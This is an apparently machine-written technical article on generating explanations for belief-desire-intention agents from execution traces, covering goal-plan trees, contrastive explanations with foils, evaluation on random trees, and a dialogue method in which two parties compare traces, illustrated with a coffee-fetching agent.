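# Explaining the behaviour of belief-desire-intention agents from their execution traces

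## BDI agents, execution traces and why-questions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that selects its actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. Programmers have built such agents for uses including air traffic management and e-health. Because the program stores all three as readable symbols, a record of one run should hold enough to answer somebody who asks "why did you do that?" Producing an answer from the record has proved harder than this suggests, and researchers have tried several quite different methods.

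### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The vocabulary of belief, desire and intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, summarise his view as being that belief and desire both drive action, while an intention controls conduct and is part of a larger, partly worked-out plan. A person can want coffee and also want to finish a letter, and neither desire settles what they do next. Deciding to go for coffee does settle it, and raises new questions about where to go and what to bring.

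Rao and Georgeff (1995) replied to two criticisms of modelling agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs all three attitudes, while sociologists and some AI researchers doubted that three are enough. Later work on explanation gives the second criticism a little support, because it usually adds preferences to the three.

Rao (1996) observed that implemented systems treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, whereas theorists had specified agents in logics too complex to run. Rao responded with AgentSpeak, a small programming language with an execution semantics, meaning exact rules for how the interpreter moves an agent from one state to the next. In AgentSpeak, saying that an agent "believes" it has money means that the statement `haveMoney` is in a store called the belief base. A goal to achieve something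 is a statement with an exclamation mark in front, and an intention is a stack of partly completed plans.

### Plans and the reasoning cycle

BDI agents rarely invent their plans, because planning from first principles takes too much computation for a system that must react in real time. Instead, programmers write the plans beforehand and the agent chooses among them as it runs. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) traces this design to the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987. AgentSpeak distils the main features of that system.

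A small example will serve from here on. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, describe an academic who is visiting another university and wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee, from a machine that needs a staff card. Ann, a colleague, has a decent pod machine in her office, also free, but Ann has to be in. The shop sells good coffee for money. An agent in this position has three plans, and in AgentSpeak the kitchen plan could look like this:

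```
+!getCoffee : staffCardAvailable
    <- !getStaffCard; goto(kitchen); getCoffee(kitchen).
```

The part before the colon is the triggering event, here the arrival of a goal to get coffee. The part between the colon and the arrow is the context condition, which some papers call a guard. The agent must believe this condition holds for the plan to be usable. The body follows the arrow. Two of its steps are actions, and `!getStaffCard` is a subgoal, for which the agent will need another plan. The office and shop plans have the same trigger but different context conditions, `AnnInOffice` and `haveMoney`.

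A change of belief can also trigger a plan. Vieira and colleagues give an example of a plan that starts when the agent learns of a concert. If the agent likes the artist, the plan sets the goal of booking tickets. A second plan then books them if the telephone is not busy.

The interpreter runs these plans by repeating a cycle. Leaving aside some bookkeeping, one turn goes as follows.

1. *Perceive.* Percepts, which are pieces of information from outside, update the belief base. Each belief that comes or goes creates an event, and so does each new goal.
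2. *Select an event* from those waiting.
3. *Find the relevant plans*, those whose trigger matches the event.
4. *Filter to the applicable plans*, the relevant ones whose context condition follows from the current beliefs. A negated condition holds if the belief base lacks the belief in question, so an agent with no information about Ann counts her as out.
5. *Choose one applicable plan.* It becomes an intention, or joins the intention that posted the subgoal.
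6. *Execute a step* of one intention, then start again.

Three of these moments involve a choice: which event to handle, which applicable plan to use and which intention to execute. AgentSpeak leaves each choice to a selection function that the programmer supplies. Jason, the best-known AgentSpeak interpreter, takes the first applicable plan in program order, as Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues point out in *AgentSpeaX*. An agent's preference for one kind of coffee over another may therefore exist only in the order of its plans, which makes it awkward to report as a reason later.

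### The coffee run and its trace

The run used throughout comes from *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026). The agent has its own staff card and money, a colleague's card is also available, and Ann is out. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. In this run the agent prefers the kitchen to the shop and its own card to a colleague's, whereas the visitor in the original story puts quality first and ranks the shop above the kitchen.

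An execution trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's percepts, belief changes, plan choices and actions in one run. Written out turn by turn, with the cycle above, the coffee run looks like this:

| Turn | Event | Applicable plans | Plan chosen | Step executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new goal `getCoffee` | kitchen, shop | kitchen | set subgoal `getStaffCard` |
| 2 | new goal `getStaffCard` | own card, colleague's card | own card | `getOwnCard` |
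| 3 | new belief `haveCard` | none | none | `goto(kitchen)` |
| 4 | new belief `at(kitchen)` | none | none | `getCoffee(kitchen)` |

In turns 3 and 4, no plan has the new belief as its trigger, so the interpreter drops the event and continues with its existing intention.

How much of this a trace preserves depends on how the logging was designed. Winikoff's formal definition of a trace includes only the sequence of actions, here `getOwnCard`, `goto(kitchen)`, `getCoffee(kitchen)`. These actions don't show that Ann was away or that the agent could have afforded the shop, so Winikoff's method also needs information about which conditions held when the agent made its choices. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more detailed logger for Jason agents. It records percepts, messages, changes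 to beliefs and to the plan library, and the selection of plans. It also follows goals and intentions from creation to removal, and records whether each action started, failed or finished. *AgentSpeaX* requires a time stamp on every state and every executed step, together with the beliefs and the plans available at that time with their variables filled in. The time stamps matter when an agent performs the same action twice for different reasons.

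Any trace covers only the past. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) pairs a BDI agent, which makes a system's executive decisions, with a separate explainer. To explain past actions, the explainer can collect stored information. To explain why the agent will not do something in future, it has to trigger a dry run of the agent's reasoning cycle and identify what blocks the relevant plan. This probably requires changes to the agent itself.

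### Why a raw trace does not explain

The obvious problem with execution traces is their length. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) print the trace of a toy example, a Mars rover with four plans that drives to a waypoint, then to a site, and drills. Those three actions take thirteen rows, each with a full list of current beliefs, and in most rows nothing visible happens. A real agent with hundreds of plans would produce a table this long in moments.

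The rows of the trace are also too low-level. Plans nest inside plans, and the lowest ones often use placeholders and programming devices that mean nothing outside the code. Dennis and Oren suspect that following them takes about as much effort as debugging a program in any other language. A developer may be content with a plan's identifier as an explanation, but Davies and Esfandiari note in *Ex-Plan* that an end user needs an answer in terms of the task, without the implementation detail.

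Reading a trace from the top can also mislead. Davies and Esfandiari use a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. The robot goes to the fridge and, instead of taking a beer out, orders five online. Someone who starts at the top of the trace soon finds the belief that there is beer in the fridge, which makes the order look absurd. It makes more sense to start from the order, find the plan it belonged to, look up that plan's context condition (the robot is at the fridge and there is no beer available), and then search upwards for the last event that changed the robot's belief about the beer. In this case, the robot found the fridge empty when it arrived. The printed excerpt has sixteen rows selected from the log, in which the decisive entry is number 78, and nothing marks that entry as more important than its neighbours. Debugging tools can automate parts of this search, but the reader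 must still know which condition to search for.

Finally, why-questions are often about something that did not happen, which an event log may not record. In the coffee run, the agent never started the office plan. An explainer can give Ann's absence as a reason only if it has information that an office plan existed.

### The goal-plan tree

That missing information is in the program, and the usual way to lay it out is a goal-plan tree, which shows which plans can achieve each goal and which subgoals and actions each plan contains. For the coffee agent it looks like this:

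- `getCoffee`: choose one
  - `getKitchenCoffee`, if a staff card is available: do in order
    - `getStaffCard`: choose one
      - `getOwnCard`, if the agent has its own card
      - `getOthersCard`, if a colleague's card is available
    - `goto(kitchen)`
    - `getCoffee(kitchen)`
  - `getOfficeCoffee`, if Ann is in: do in order
    - `goto(office)`, `getPod`, `getCoffee(office)`
  - `getShopCoffee`, if the agent has money: do in order
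    - `goto(shop)`, `pay(shop)`, `getCoffee(shop)`

The leaves are actions. Each can have a precondition, which must hold before the agent can do it, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. For example, making coffee in the kitchen requires the agent to have a card and be in the kitchen, and the two preceding steps make both conditions true.

Every other node is a goal, and Winikoff distinguishes five types. At an *all* node the agent does all the children in any order, and at a *seq* node it does them in sequence. The other three types represent choices. At a *one* node the agent can pick any child whose condition holds, as at `getCoffee` and `getStaffCard` above. At an *sone* node the agent goes through the children in a set order and takes a child only if the conditions of all earlier ones fail, which is how Jason behaves. An *xone* node has options that can never be available together.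 These distinctions affect what counts as a reason. For example, if the agent took the first plan whose condition held, the conditions of the plans further down the list played no part in the choice.

The tree, which is the same for every run, includes going to Ann's office as an option. A sufficiently detailed trace of this run shows that the option was not available to the agent.

### Why-questions and foils

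BDI agents seemed easy to explain because people explain each other in much the same terms. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004) the coffee paper draws on, found that people explain deliberate actions by giving reasons, which he sorted into desires, beliefs and what he called valuings (likes or dislikes of an action or its outcome). The explanation literature uses "valuing" a bit more narrowly, for a recorded preference for one available option over another. "I wanted kitchen coffee" is a desire, "I had my card" is a belief, and "I prefer the kitchen to the shop" is a valuing. In a suitably built agent, each corresponds to something in the data, so it seemed that an explainer need only report that data. Early work by Maaike Harbers and colleagues took roughly this approach, selecting beliefs and goals from a log of the agent's behaviour.

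Malle's findings are good evidence about which vocabulary listeners will understand, but much weaker evidence about which of a real agent's hundreds of beliefs an explanation should mention. People explaining themselves leave out whatever they think the listener already knows, and a log does not record what the listener knows.

In his 2019 review of social-science research on explanation, Tim Miller concluded that most human explanations are contrastive. They answer "why did you do X instead of F?", even when the asker leaves the last part unsaid. F, the alternative that did not happen, is called the foil. Davies and Esfandiari describe two histories that are the same up to some point and then diverge, one leading to what the agent did and the other to what the asker expected. The question therefore narrows the answer, which only needs to explain the divergence. For example, an answer to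 why the agent got coffee in the kitchen instead of at the shop doesn't need to mention Ann.

A contrastive question is about why the agent acted as it did, and it mentions an alternative only to narrow the answer, whereas a counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a situation that never arose.

Intuitively, a valid foil is something the agent could have done in place of X but did not. Checking this exactly would mean searching through possible runs, so Winikoff substitutes a test on the tree: X and the foil F must lie under different children of a choice node, and each must be a possible first action of its own child. For `getOwnCard` the valid foils are `getOthersCard`, `goto(office)` and `goto(shop)`. The action `goto(kitchen)` has none, because the agent had already chosen the kitchen when it went for its card. An observer who saw the agent set off down the corridor,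 but had not seen the card, might well still ask "why the kitchen and not the shop?" Winikoff uses the test chiefly to suggest foils when the asker has not named one, and the choice point identified from the tree can then differ from the one the observer has in mind.

Researchers have developed five main ways to answer why-questions about BDI agents. Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues take beliefs, desires and valuings from the goal-plan tree and use the trace to find which of them applied. Dennis and Oren have two parties, whose traces of the same run may differ, reveal them to each other step by step until they find where they disagree. Panisson and colleagues use argumentation schemes (reusable patterns of defeasible inference) to build arguments from the agent's reasoning, then turn these into natural-language sentences. Rodriguez and Thangarajah use design patterns to build explanation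 into the agent from the start, so that it reports each of its decisions. A fifth group of methods, which includes *Ex-Plan*, *AgentSpeaX* and the framework of Yan and colleagues, analyses the logs of AgentSpeak programs.

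## Reading beliefs, desires and preferences off the goal-plan tree

A BDI agent can reach an action only through the nodes above it in the goal-plan tree. The goals on that path are those the agent was pursuing, the conditions are those it believed to hold, and the branches leading off the path are the alternatives it passed over. So the tree contains the candidate reasons for the action, and an explainer only has to work out which applied in a given run. Researchers first did this with a few simple patterns and later with a general set of rules.

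### Fixed patterns

In 2010, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, presented an agent model for training simulations, where trainees learn more if they understand why the virtual characters act as they do. Sado and colleagues explain that in this line of work the agent logs all its earlier mental states and actions, and when somebody asks about an action, an algorithm selects beliefs and goals from the log for the answer. The difficult part is the selection, because several beliefs and goals can explain the same action. If a boy opens a window, "he believed someone was outside" and "he wanted to see who was outside" both explain it, and a longer log contains many more candidates.

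Developers could plug different selection algorithms into the model, and Harbers and colleagues compared four of them with 20 participants. Broekens, Harbers and colleagues, in *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, used three fixed patterns: give the parent goal, give the belief that enabled the action, or give the goal or action that comes next. For the coffee agent that has just fetched its own card, these patterns would produce roughly the following:

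- Parent goal: "I wanted a staff card."
- Enabling belief: "I had my own card."
- Next action: "I was about to go to the kitchen."

All three answers are short and true, and they need only the agent's own model. Broekens and colleagues list this as the benefit of the approach, and the quality of the explanations as its possible drawback. Here the explanations are poor for anyone who wonders why the agent wasn't on its way to the shop. The agent made that choice at the top of the tree, far from the card, because of a preference, and none of the patterns covers preferences.

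### The extraction rules

Winikoff and colleagues replaced the patterns with a general function in *Why Bad Coffee?* (2021). It takes a question, a tree and a trace, and returns a set of explanatory factors, chiefly desires, beliefs and valuings. Winikoff restated the function in 2026, with those three kinds of factor only, in a form that is easier to work through by hand. Leaving aside some variations for different node types, the factors that explain an action X are:

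```
  { D: N          N is a goal above X, and not a choice node }
∪ { B: pre(A)     A is X or an action done before X;
                  leave out whatever an earlier step was bound to achieve }
∪ { B: cond(N)    N is X or a node above X }
∪ { B: not cond(S)   S is a rejected option whose condition was false }
∪ { V: S < C      S is a rejected option whose condition was true,
                  C is the option the agent chose instead }
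```

D, B and V stand for desire, belief and valuing. `pre` is an action's precondition, and `cond` is the condition on a node. A rejected option is a sibling of the chosen branch at a choice node somewhere above X.

The desires come from the goals above X. The rule skips choice nodes because their children carry more information. For example, "I want to get kitchen coffee" implies "I want to get coffee", so giving both is unnecessary.

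Two kinds of belief explain why the agent could do X. The first covers the preconditions of X and of every action before it, since the agent could not have reached X without them. Many of these are trivial, so the rule leaves out any that an earlier step in a fixed sequence brought about. For example, getting coffee at the shop requires being there, but going to the shop always comes first, so the answer omits that precondition. The second kind covers the conditions on the path down the tree to X, such as having money for the shop plan.

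The remaining factors explain why the agent chose this branch over the others. For each option the agent rejected, the explanation includes a belief that the option's condition was false or, if the condition was true and the agent could have taken the option, a valuing. Each rejected option at an ordinary choice node therefore adds exactly one factor, so a goal with many plans will produce a long explanation whatever the agent does.

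Psychology has a similar distinction between being able to act and choosing to act. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, a guide from the developers of the agent programming language GOAL, summarises Malle's distinction between reasons and enabling factors. Enabling factors, such as skills, opportunities and removed obstacles, explain how somebody managed to do something rather than why they wanted to. People use reasons in about 80% of their explanations of intentional behaviour. A precondition such as "I had my own card" is formally a belief of the agent, but it seems to function as an enabling factor, so a listener may accept it as true and still feel that it doesn't answer the question.

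### Six factors for one staff card

In the coffee run, the agent first fetched its own card (`getOwnCard`). It had money, a colleague's card was available and Ann was out. Three nodes lie above this action, from the bottom up: the choice between cards (`getStaffCard`), the kitchen plan (`getKitchenCoffee`) and the choice between sources of coffee (`getCoffee`).

The kitchen plan is the only node that is not a choice node, so it supplies the single desire. The action and its branch share the condition `ownCard`, but this belief appears only once because an explanation is a set. The kitchen plan adds the condition `staffCardAvailable`. When choosing between cards, the agent rejected a colleague's card that it could have used, which gives a valuing. When choosing between sources, it rejected the office because Ann was out, which gives a belief, and the shop although it had money, which gives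 another valuing.

Winikoff arrives at the same six factors. In English, the answer to "Why did you get your own card?" would be "I wanted kitchen coffee, I had my own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, I prefer my own card to a colleague's, and I prefer the kitchen to the shop." This answer is complete, but long for such a simple question.

If somebody instead asks about the last action, making coffee in the kitchen, the same rules give five factors. The preference between cards is no longer one of them, because the choice of card is not above this action in the tree.

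### How node types change the answer

The discussion above treats both choices in the coffee tree as *one* nodes. At an *sone* node, where the agent takes the first available option in a fixed order, the rule includes only the options before the chosen one. Those options must all have been unavailable, so there are no valuings.

Jason agents choose this way by default, which gives a quite different coffee answer. Suppose the programmer lists the kitchen plan first and the agent's own card before a colleague's. The agent takes the first option both times, so no option precedes the chosen one, and the answer has three factors instead of six: I wanted kitchen coffee, I had my own card, and a staff card was available. This answer is accurate, but it omits the only reason the agent didn't go to the shop, which is that the shop plan comes later in the program. Program order is not a desire, a belief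 or a valuing, so no question about the shop will reveal it.

The options at an *xone* node exclude each other, so a listener who knows that the chosen option's condition was true can infer that the other conditions were false. The answer therefore omits the other options. The label is there for the explanation, which depends on the developer applying it correctly. If a developer wrongly marked the choice between coffee sources as *xone*, the answer would leave out both Ann's absence and the preference for the kitchen over the shop.

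Whether a node is *seq* or *all* affects which preconditions the answer includes. The kitchen plan is a *seq* node, so its earlier steps must have achieved both preconditions of making the coffee (having a card and being in the kitchen), and the answer leaves them out. If it were an *all* node, its children could come in any order, so neither precondition would be guaranteed. The answer would then include both, giving seven factors for making the coffee instead of five.

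### Preferences, preparation and failure

The valuing rule derives a preference from a choice. The agent could have gone to the shop but went to the kitchen, so it must prefer the kitchen. On its own, this explanation nearly restates the behaviour, and a listener could fairly ask why the agent prefers the kitchen.

The 2021 method addresses this, but it requires more work from the developer. Winikoff and colleagues annotate each option with its effects on the factors that matter to the user, here coffee quality, cost and distance. The shop, for instance, counts as very good and expensive, at a distance that depends on where the agent starts. A second algorithm turns the comparison into English, accounting for which factor matters most. It can generate an explanation that the agent chose the kitchen, despite caring most about quality, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop.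 That is a much better reason than "I prefer the kitchen", provided that the agent actually chooses by comparing these annotations. If it chooses by program order and a developer adds the annotations later, the explanation is a rationalisation.

Besides desires, beliefs and valuings, the 2021 function has two other kinds of factor. One is the preparatory factor, which takes the form "I did this in order to be able to do that later". It applies when an action brings about something that a later action needs, and the later action can only come after it. For example, the agent went to the kitchen because it had to be there to get coffee. When the agent pays at the shop, the generated answer includes its money, the quality of the shop's coffee, the need to pay in order to get coffee, and the desire for shop coffee.

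The other addition deals with failure. Suppose the visitor sets off for Ann's office, but Ann has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, so he goes to the shop. When asked why, he should mention that he tried to get pod coffee and failed. Winikoff and colleagues therefore exclude failed branches from the ordinary rules and report them separately. The ordinary rules would omit the failure and also infer a false preference. Because Ann was in when the visitor chose her office, they would count the office as an available option that he rejected, and would report that he prefers the shop, even though he tried the office first.

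Winikoff's 2026 definition includes only desires, beliefs and valuings, so it suits runs in which nothing went wrong. Dropping the preparatory factors probably matters little, because people in one of the team's surveys did not prefer explanations that included them. Losing failure handling is more serious for a robot or any other agent whose plans often fail.

### Contrast as a filter

Six factors are too many for most listeners, and real trees produce more. Winikoff shortens the answer by using the foil, the alternative that the asker had in mind. When somebody asks "why X instead of F?", the agent still explains why it did X, but leaves out whatever does not help to explain why it didn't do F. The definition makes four changes to the rules:

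- Desires and path conditions now come only from nodes that lie above X and not above F. A goal that both actions serve can't explain the choice between them.
- Of the preconditions, only those of X itself remain.
- Rejected options count only at those same nodes and at the closest common ancestor of X and F, which is where the agent decided between them.
- If the common ancestor is an *sone* node, options earlier in the order than the foil's branch drop out as well.

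The reason for dropping earlier preconditions comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Winikoff argues that by asking about X, the asker implies that X was the first action they did not expect, and so that they accept everything before it. This seems reasonable if the asker watched the whole run, but someone who came in halfway through may be asking about X because it is the first thing they saw.

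Suppose an agent with no money tries the shop first, then Ann's office, then the kitchen, and ends up fetching its card. Under the *sone* rule, the explanation of why it didn't go to the office includes Ann's absence but omits the lack of money, because the agent had already ruled out the shop when it considered the office.

For the original coffee run, the question "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" compares two actions directly under the choice between cards, so they have the same ancestors. The explanation therefore leaves out the desire for kitchen coffee and the condition that a staff card was available. It also leaves out Ann and the shop, because the choice of coffee source is higher than the closest common ancestor. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and that it prefers that card to a colleague's.

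### A foil that removes nothing

That is a large reduction, but it depends heavily on the foil. Suppose the asker wants to know why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop. The closest common ancestor is now the top of the tree. The kitchen plan lies above the card but not above the shop, so its desire and its condition both stay. Both choice nodes count, so all three rejected options stay too. The precondition stays as before, so the explanation keeps all six factors.

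| Factor | Instead of a colleague's card | Instead of going to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | dropped | kept |
| I had my own card | kept | kept |
| A staff card was available | dropped | kept |
| Ann was not in her office | dropped | kept |
| I prefer my own card to a colleague's | kept | kept |
| I prefer the kitchen to the shop | dropped | kept |

A person would probably answer this question with the last row alone. Ann's absence can't explain why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop, since it affected neither. The preference between cards mattered only once the agent had chosen the kitchen. The filter keeps both because it selects by position in the tree. If the common ancestor is a *one* node, the filter keeps every option rejected there, including those unrelated to the foil. Below the common ancestor, it keeps everything on the path to X. In *AgentSpeaX*,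 Winikoff and colleagues describe a stricter version, which keeps beliefs and valuings about alternatives only if those alternatives are relevant to the foil. On a natural reading, this would remove the belief about Ann's absence.

So a contrastive question shortens the answer in two situations. When X and F branch apart low in the tree, as the two cards do, everything higher up drops out. When X comes late in the run, the preconditions of earlier actions drop out. Fetching the card was the agent's first action, and going to the shop branches off from it at the very top of the tree, so there was nothing to remove. If the asker waits until the agent walks to the kitchen and then asks why it didn't go to the shop, the answer shrinks from five factors to four. It loses the belief about having its own card, which belonged to an earlier action.

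This is awkward because questions about distant foils are likely to be common. People often see what an agent does but know little of its plans, so it is more natural for them to ask "why are you going there at all?" than to ask whose card it picked up.

When the asker leaves the foil unsaid, Winikoff has the explainer collect all the valid foils for X and take the union of the answers, so it drops a factor only if every foil would remove it. The length of the explanation therefore depends largely on the most distant valid foil. Fetching the card has three valid foils: a colleague's card, the office and the shop. The office and the shop each keep all six factors, so the implicit question "why did you get your own card?" gets the full answer again.

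For an action without any valid foil, such as going to the kitchen, the union is empty, so the definition, taken literally, returns no explanation. A working explainer would have to give the full answer instead or ask the listener what they had expected.

### The test on random trees

Winikoff measured the saving on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels, and between two and five children for every goal. Below the top level, each node had a 50% chance of being an action. Winikoff based these numbers on a tree that Broekens and colleagues had built for a pancake-making agent, which had 22 nodes, 14 of them actions. The generator alternated levels where the agent must carry out all of a node's children with levels where it must choose among them, and picked the exact node types at random.

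For every action in a tree, the program generated a run that contained the action and made the conditions on the chosen path true. It set the conditions of the other options at random at a *one* node, made them all false at an *xone* node, and made those of the earlier options false at an *sone* node. Then it counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

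The median contrastive explanation stayed at roughly the same length once full explanations had more than about ten factors, so the saving grew as full explanations got longer. Winikoff also found substantial reductions on two trees from the Intention Progression Competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

The result supports the method, but how the trees were built partly guarantees it. With these limits, the path down to an action can supply at most 13 factors: two desires, two conditions, the action's own precondition, and eight rejected options at two choice nodes. Any other factor must be a precondition of an earlier action, and the filter always removes those. The filter therefore removes at least 12 factors from a full explanation with 25, and no contrastive explanation can have more than 13.

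Because of the generator, the full explanation also contains unusually many earlier preconditions. In the published code, actions have preconditions but no postconditions, so no step achieves what a later step needs, and the full explanation has to list every precondition separately. In a designed plan, such as the one for kitchen coffee, earlier steps exist largely to make later ones possible, so the full explanation would be shorter.

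The choice of foil also affects how much contrast shortens an explanation. The program tested explicit, valid foils one at a time. It did not count actions without a valid foil or questions with an implicit foil, where the union can restore much of the length. For the coffee example, the paper reports six factors in the full explanation and two in the contrastive one, but these figures are for the nearest foil. With either of the other two valid foils, both explanations have six factors.

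The shape of the trees can even determine the length of an explanation. An earlier generator by Yao and Wu builds very regular trees, and Winikoff points out that all contrastive explanations within any one of these trees have the same length. Each consists of one desire, two conditions, and one factor for each rejected option at the nearest choice. Measurements on trees from deployed agents would be more informative than those on trees from either generator.

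### What the method needs

The rules themselves are cheap to run, and the 2021 paper gives a linear-time algorithm. The cost lies in supplying their input.

These explanations need a goal-plan tree with the right type on each node. For a simple AgentSpeak program, a developer can build one by matching each subgoal to the plans it triggers. But a plan that eventually posts its own goal again would produce an endless tree, and if an agent performs the same action twice, the tree has only one node for the two decisions. Winikoff and colleagues later added time stamps in *AgentSpeaX* to deal with both problems.

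They also need preconditions and postconditions for the actions, which core AgentSpeak does not have, so somebody must write them. A missing precondition leaves a reason out of the explanation, while a missing postcondition can add an unnecessary one. For example, an explainer that doesn't know that `goto(kitchen)` puts the agent in the kitchen will report that the agent was in the kitchen as a reason for making coffee there.

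The most demanding requirement is a record of which conditions held at each choice, including the conditions of options that the agent did not take. In the random-tree test, the program set these values itself. In a real run, the interpreter has to save them when the agent chooses, because looking them up later can produce the wrong explanation. For example, Ann might be out when the agent goes for its card but come back while it is making coffee. If somebody then asks why it went for its card, an explainer that consults the current beliefs will find that Ann is in. It will treat her office as an option that the agent could have taken, and will report that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to hers.

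## Dialogue in which two parties reveal their traces

An explainer that works from the goal-plan tree gets only the foil from the person asking. Suppose two visitors ask the coffee agent why it fetched its card instead of going to the shop. One thinks the agent prefers shop coffee to kitchen coffee. The other knows the agent's preference but doesn't realise a staff card was available. Winikoff's filter gives both visitors the same six factors, although each visitor is missing only one fact.

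Dennis and Oren assume that somebody who asks why an agent did something already has a picture of the run, made up of the agent's plans, how it ranks them, and what it perceived. If the agent's action surprises them, their picture must differ from the agent's somewhere, and an explanation succeeds when it finds the difference. The two parties look for it in a dialogue, each revealing a little of their own trace at a time. People explain things to each other in much the same way, with the listener's questions helping the speaker skip what both already know.

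The two parties could be onlookers discussing a third agent, but Dennis and Oren expect that one will usually be the agent itself and the other a human.

### A minimal BDI language

Dennis and Oren defined a very small language, SimpleBDI, so that they could state the rules of the dialogue exactly. Each SimpleBDI plan has a numerical priority, a guard (its context condition), some belief updates and at most one action. It has no triggering event or subgoals.

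The interpreter repeats three stages, each of which takes one time step:

1. *Perceive.* It takes the next event from a list of outside events and updates the beliefs.
2. *Select.* It collects the plans whose guards hold and keeps those with the highest priority. If several remain, it picks one at random.
3. *Execute.* It applies the chosen plan's belief updates and performs its action, if there is one.

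The belief base starts empty, so every belief in a run comes from either a percept or a plan. The dialogue depends on this because it means the question "why did you believe that?" always has an answer.

Part of the coffee agent could look like this in SimpleBDI, with priorities in brackets:

```
goal_coffee, staffCardAvailable  -(3)>  -goal_coffee, +goal_card
goal_coffee, haveMoney           -(2)>  -goal_coffee, do(goto(shop))
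goal_card, ownCard               -(3)>  -goal_card, +step2, do(getOwnCard)
step2                            -(4)>  -step2, +step3, do(goto(kitchen))
step3                            -(4)>  -step3, do(getCoffee(kitchen))
```

In the first line, an agent that wants coffee and believes a staff card is available replaces the goal of getting coffee with the goal of getting a card. The second line is the start of the shop plan, which has a lower priority.

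### Translating richer agents

SimpleBDI lacks goals, plans with several actions, and the ability to pursue several intentions at once, all of which languages such as Jason provide. Dennis and Oren argue that a programmer can reproduce all three.

Goals become beliefs, such as `goal_coffee` above. The translation depends on the type of goal. With a *perform* goal, the agent carries out a plan and doesn't check whether it worked, so the plan itself deletes the belief. An *achievement* goal has to persist until the world is as the agent wants it, so a separate plan deletes the belief when that happens. Dennis and Oren leave out maintenance goals, which few languages implement.

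A sequence of actions becomes a chain of plans linked by placeholder beliefs. In the example, fetching the card adds the belief `step2`, which makes the next plan applicable. That plan deletes `step2` and adds `step3`. Later plans generally need higher priorities, because an earlier plan's guard may still hold and the agent could otherwise start again from the beginning.

An agent needs several intentions mainly so that it can interrupt one activity for another, for example when a moving robot has to make an emergency stop. SimpleBDI uses priorities instead. Every plan contains only one action, so the agent chooses a plan again after each action. If the plan for dealing with danger has a higher priority than the plan for moving, the robot will move until it detects danger and then deal with that first.

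Dennis and Oren present these translations informally, without proving that the translated agent always behaves like the original. They also concede that the resulting programs are "more verbose and opaque", and that turning another language's traces into dialogues that mean something to a user will be non-trivial. For example, if a user asked the translated coffee agent why it went to the kitchen, it would answer that it had selected the fourth plan. If the user then asked why it had selected that plan, it would answer that it believed `step2`. This is true of the translated program, but `step2` appears nowhere in the original agent and would mean nothing to the user. A usable system would have to translate its answers back into the original agent's terms.

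The language also has no variables, so a plan that works for any room needs a separate copy for each room.

Translating a Jason program into SimpleBDI requires writing its program order as priorities. This is a clear benefit because it gives the two parties something definite to disagree about. The extraction rules for goal-plan trees could not provide that order.

### What each party holds

Each participant in the dialogue has three traces, all of the same length:

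- M is the participant's own version of the run, which they take to be correct.
- O is what the other party has revealed so far.
- Ō is what the other party has ruled out so far, such as a belief they say the agent did not hold.

O and Ō start empty and grow during the dialogue, while M stays fixed. A participant finds a disagreement by comparing M with the other two. The disagreement may be over a belief, a percept, an action, the plan selected at some moment, or the plan library and its priorities.

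The moves are as follows. A and B stand for an action and a belief, and most moves also specify a time.

| Move | Meaning | What it can follow |
|---|---|---|
| why not A | Why did the agent not do A? | nothing; it opens the dialogue |
| why A | Why did the agent do A? | nothing, or "why not A" |
| did A | The agent did do A | "why not A" |
| didn't A | The agent did not do A | "why A" |
| assert plan | The agent selected this plan | a why-question about an action or belief, or a rival plan |
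| why plan | Why did it select this plan? | "assert plan" |
| not in library | I know of no such plan | "assert plan" |
| precedence | This plan ranks at least as high as that one | two rival plans |
| assert belief | The agent believed B from one time to another | "why plan" |
| deny belief | The agent did not believe B in this period | "assert belief" |
| why belief, why not belief | Why did it believe B, or not believe it? | an assertion or denial of B |
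| percept | A percept added or removed B | a why-question about B |
| accept | I agree | an assertion or denial |

Participants can assert only what is in their own M. Asking why does not commit the asker to anything. A participant who asserts a belief must state the whole period during which it held, and the other participant can object to any part of that period that runs up to its end.

Every move stays open until a suitable reply closes it, and the dialogue ends when no move is open. Turns have no fixed order. An agent asked why it selected a plan can list the beliefs in the guard all at once or raise them one by one for the two parties to discuss. Neither party may make the same move twice.

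Unusually, the agent answers "why not A?" with its own question, "why did you expect A?", unless A did happen. The asker then has to name and defend the plan they had in mind, supplying the whole chain of plans and beliefs that would have led to A. The tree-based method doesn't require this, because a foil there is just an action somewhere else in the tree.

The dialogue goes differently for the two visitors at the start of this section. Both begin by asking why the agent didn't go to the shop and explain that they expected the shop plan. The agent replies that it selected the kitchen plan. The first visitor claims that the shop plan has precedence, which reveals how the visitor and the agent differ. The second asks why the agent selected the kitchen plan, and the agent answers that a staff card was available. When the visitor asks why it believed that, the agent answers that it had perceived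 one.

### The rover that stopped

Dennis and Oren implemented SimpleBDI and the dialogue in Python. Their system runs the same program in two software agents and can feed them different percepts. It then compares the agents' lists of actions, finds a point where they diverge and starts a dialogue there. Dennis and Oren call one of the agents "the human", but no people took part.

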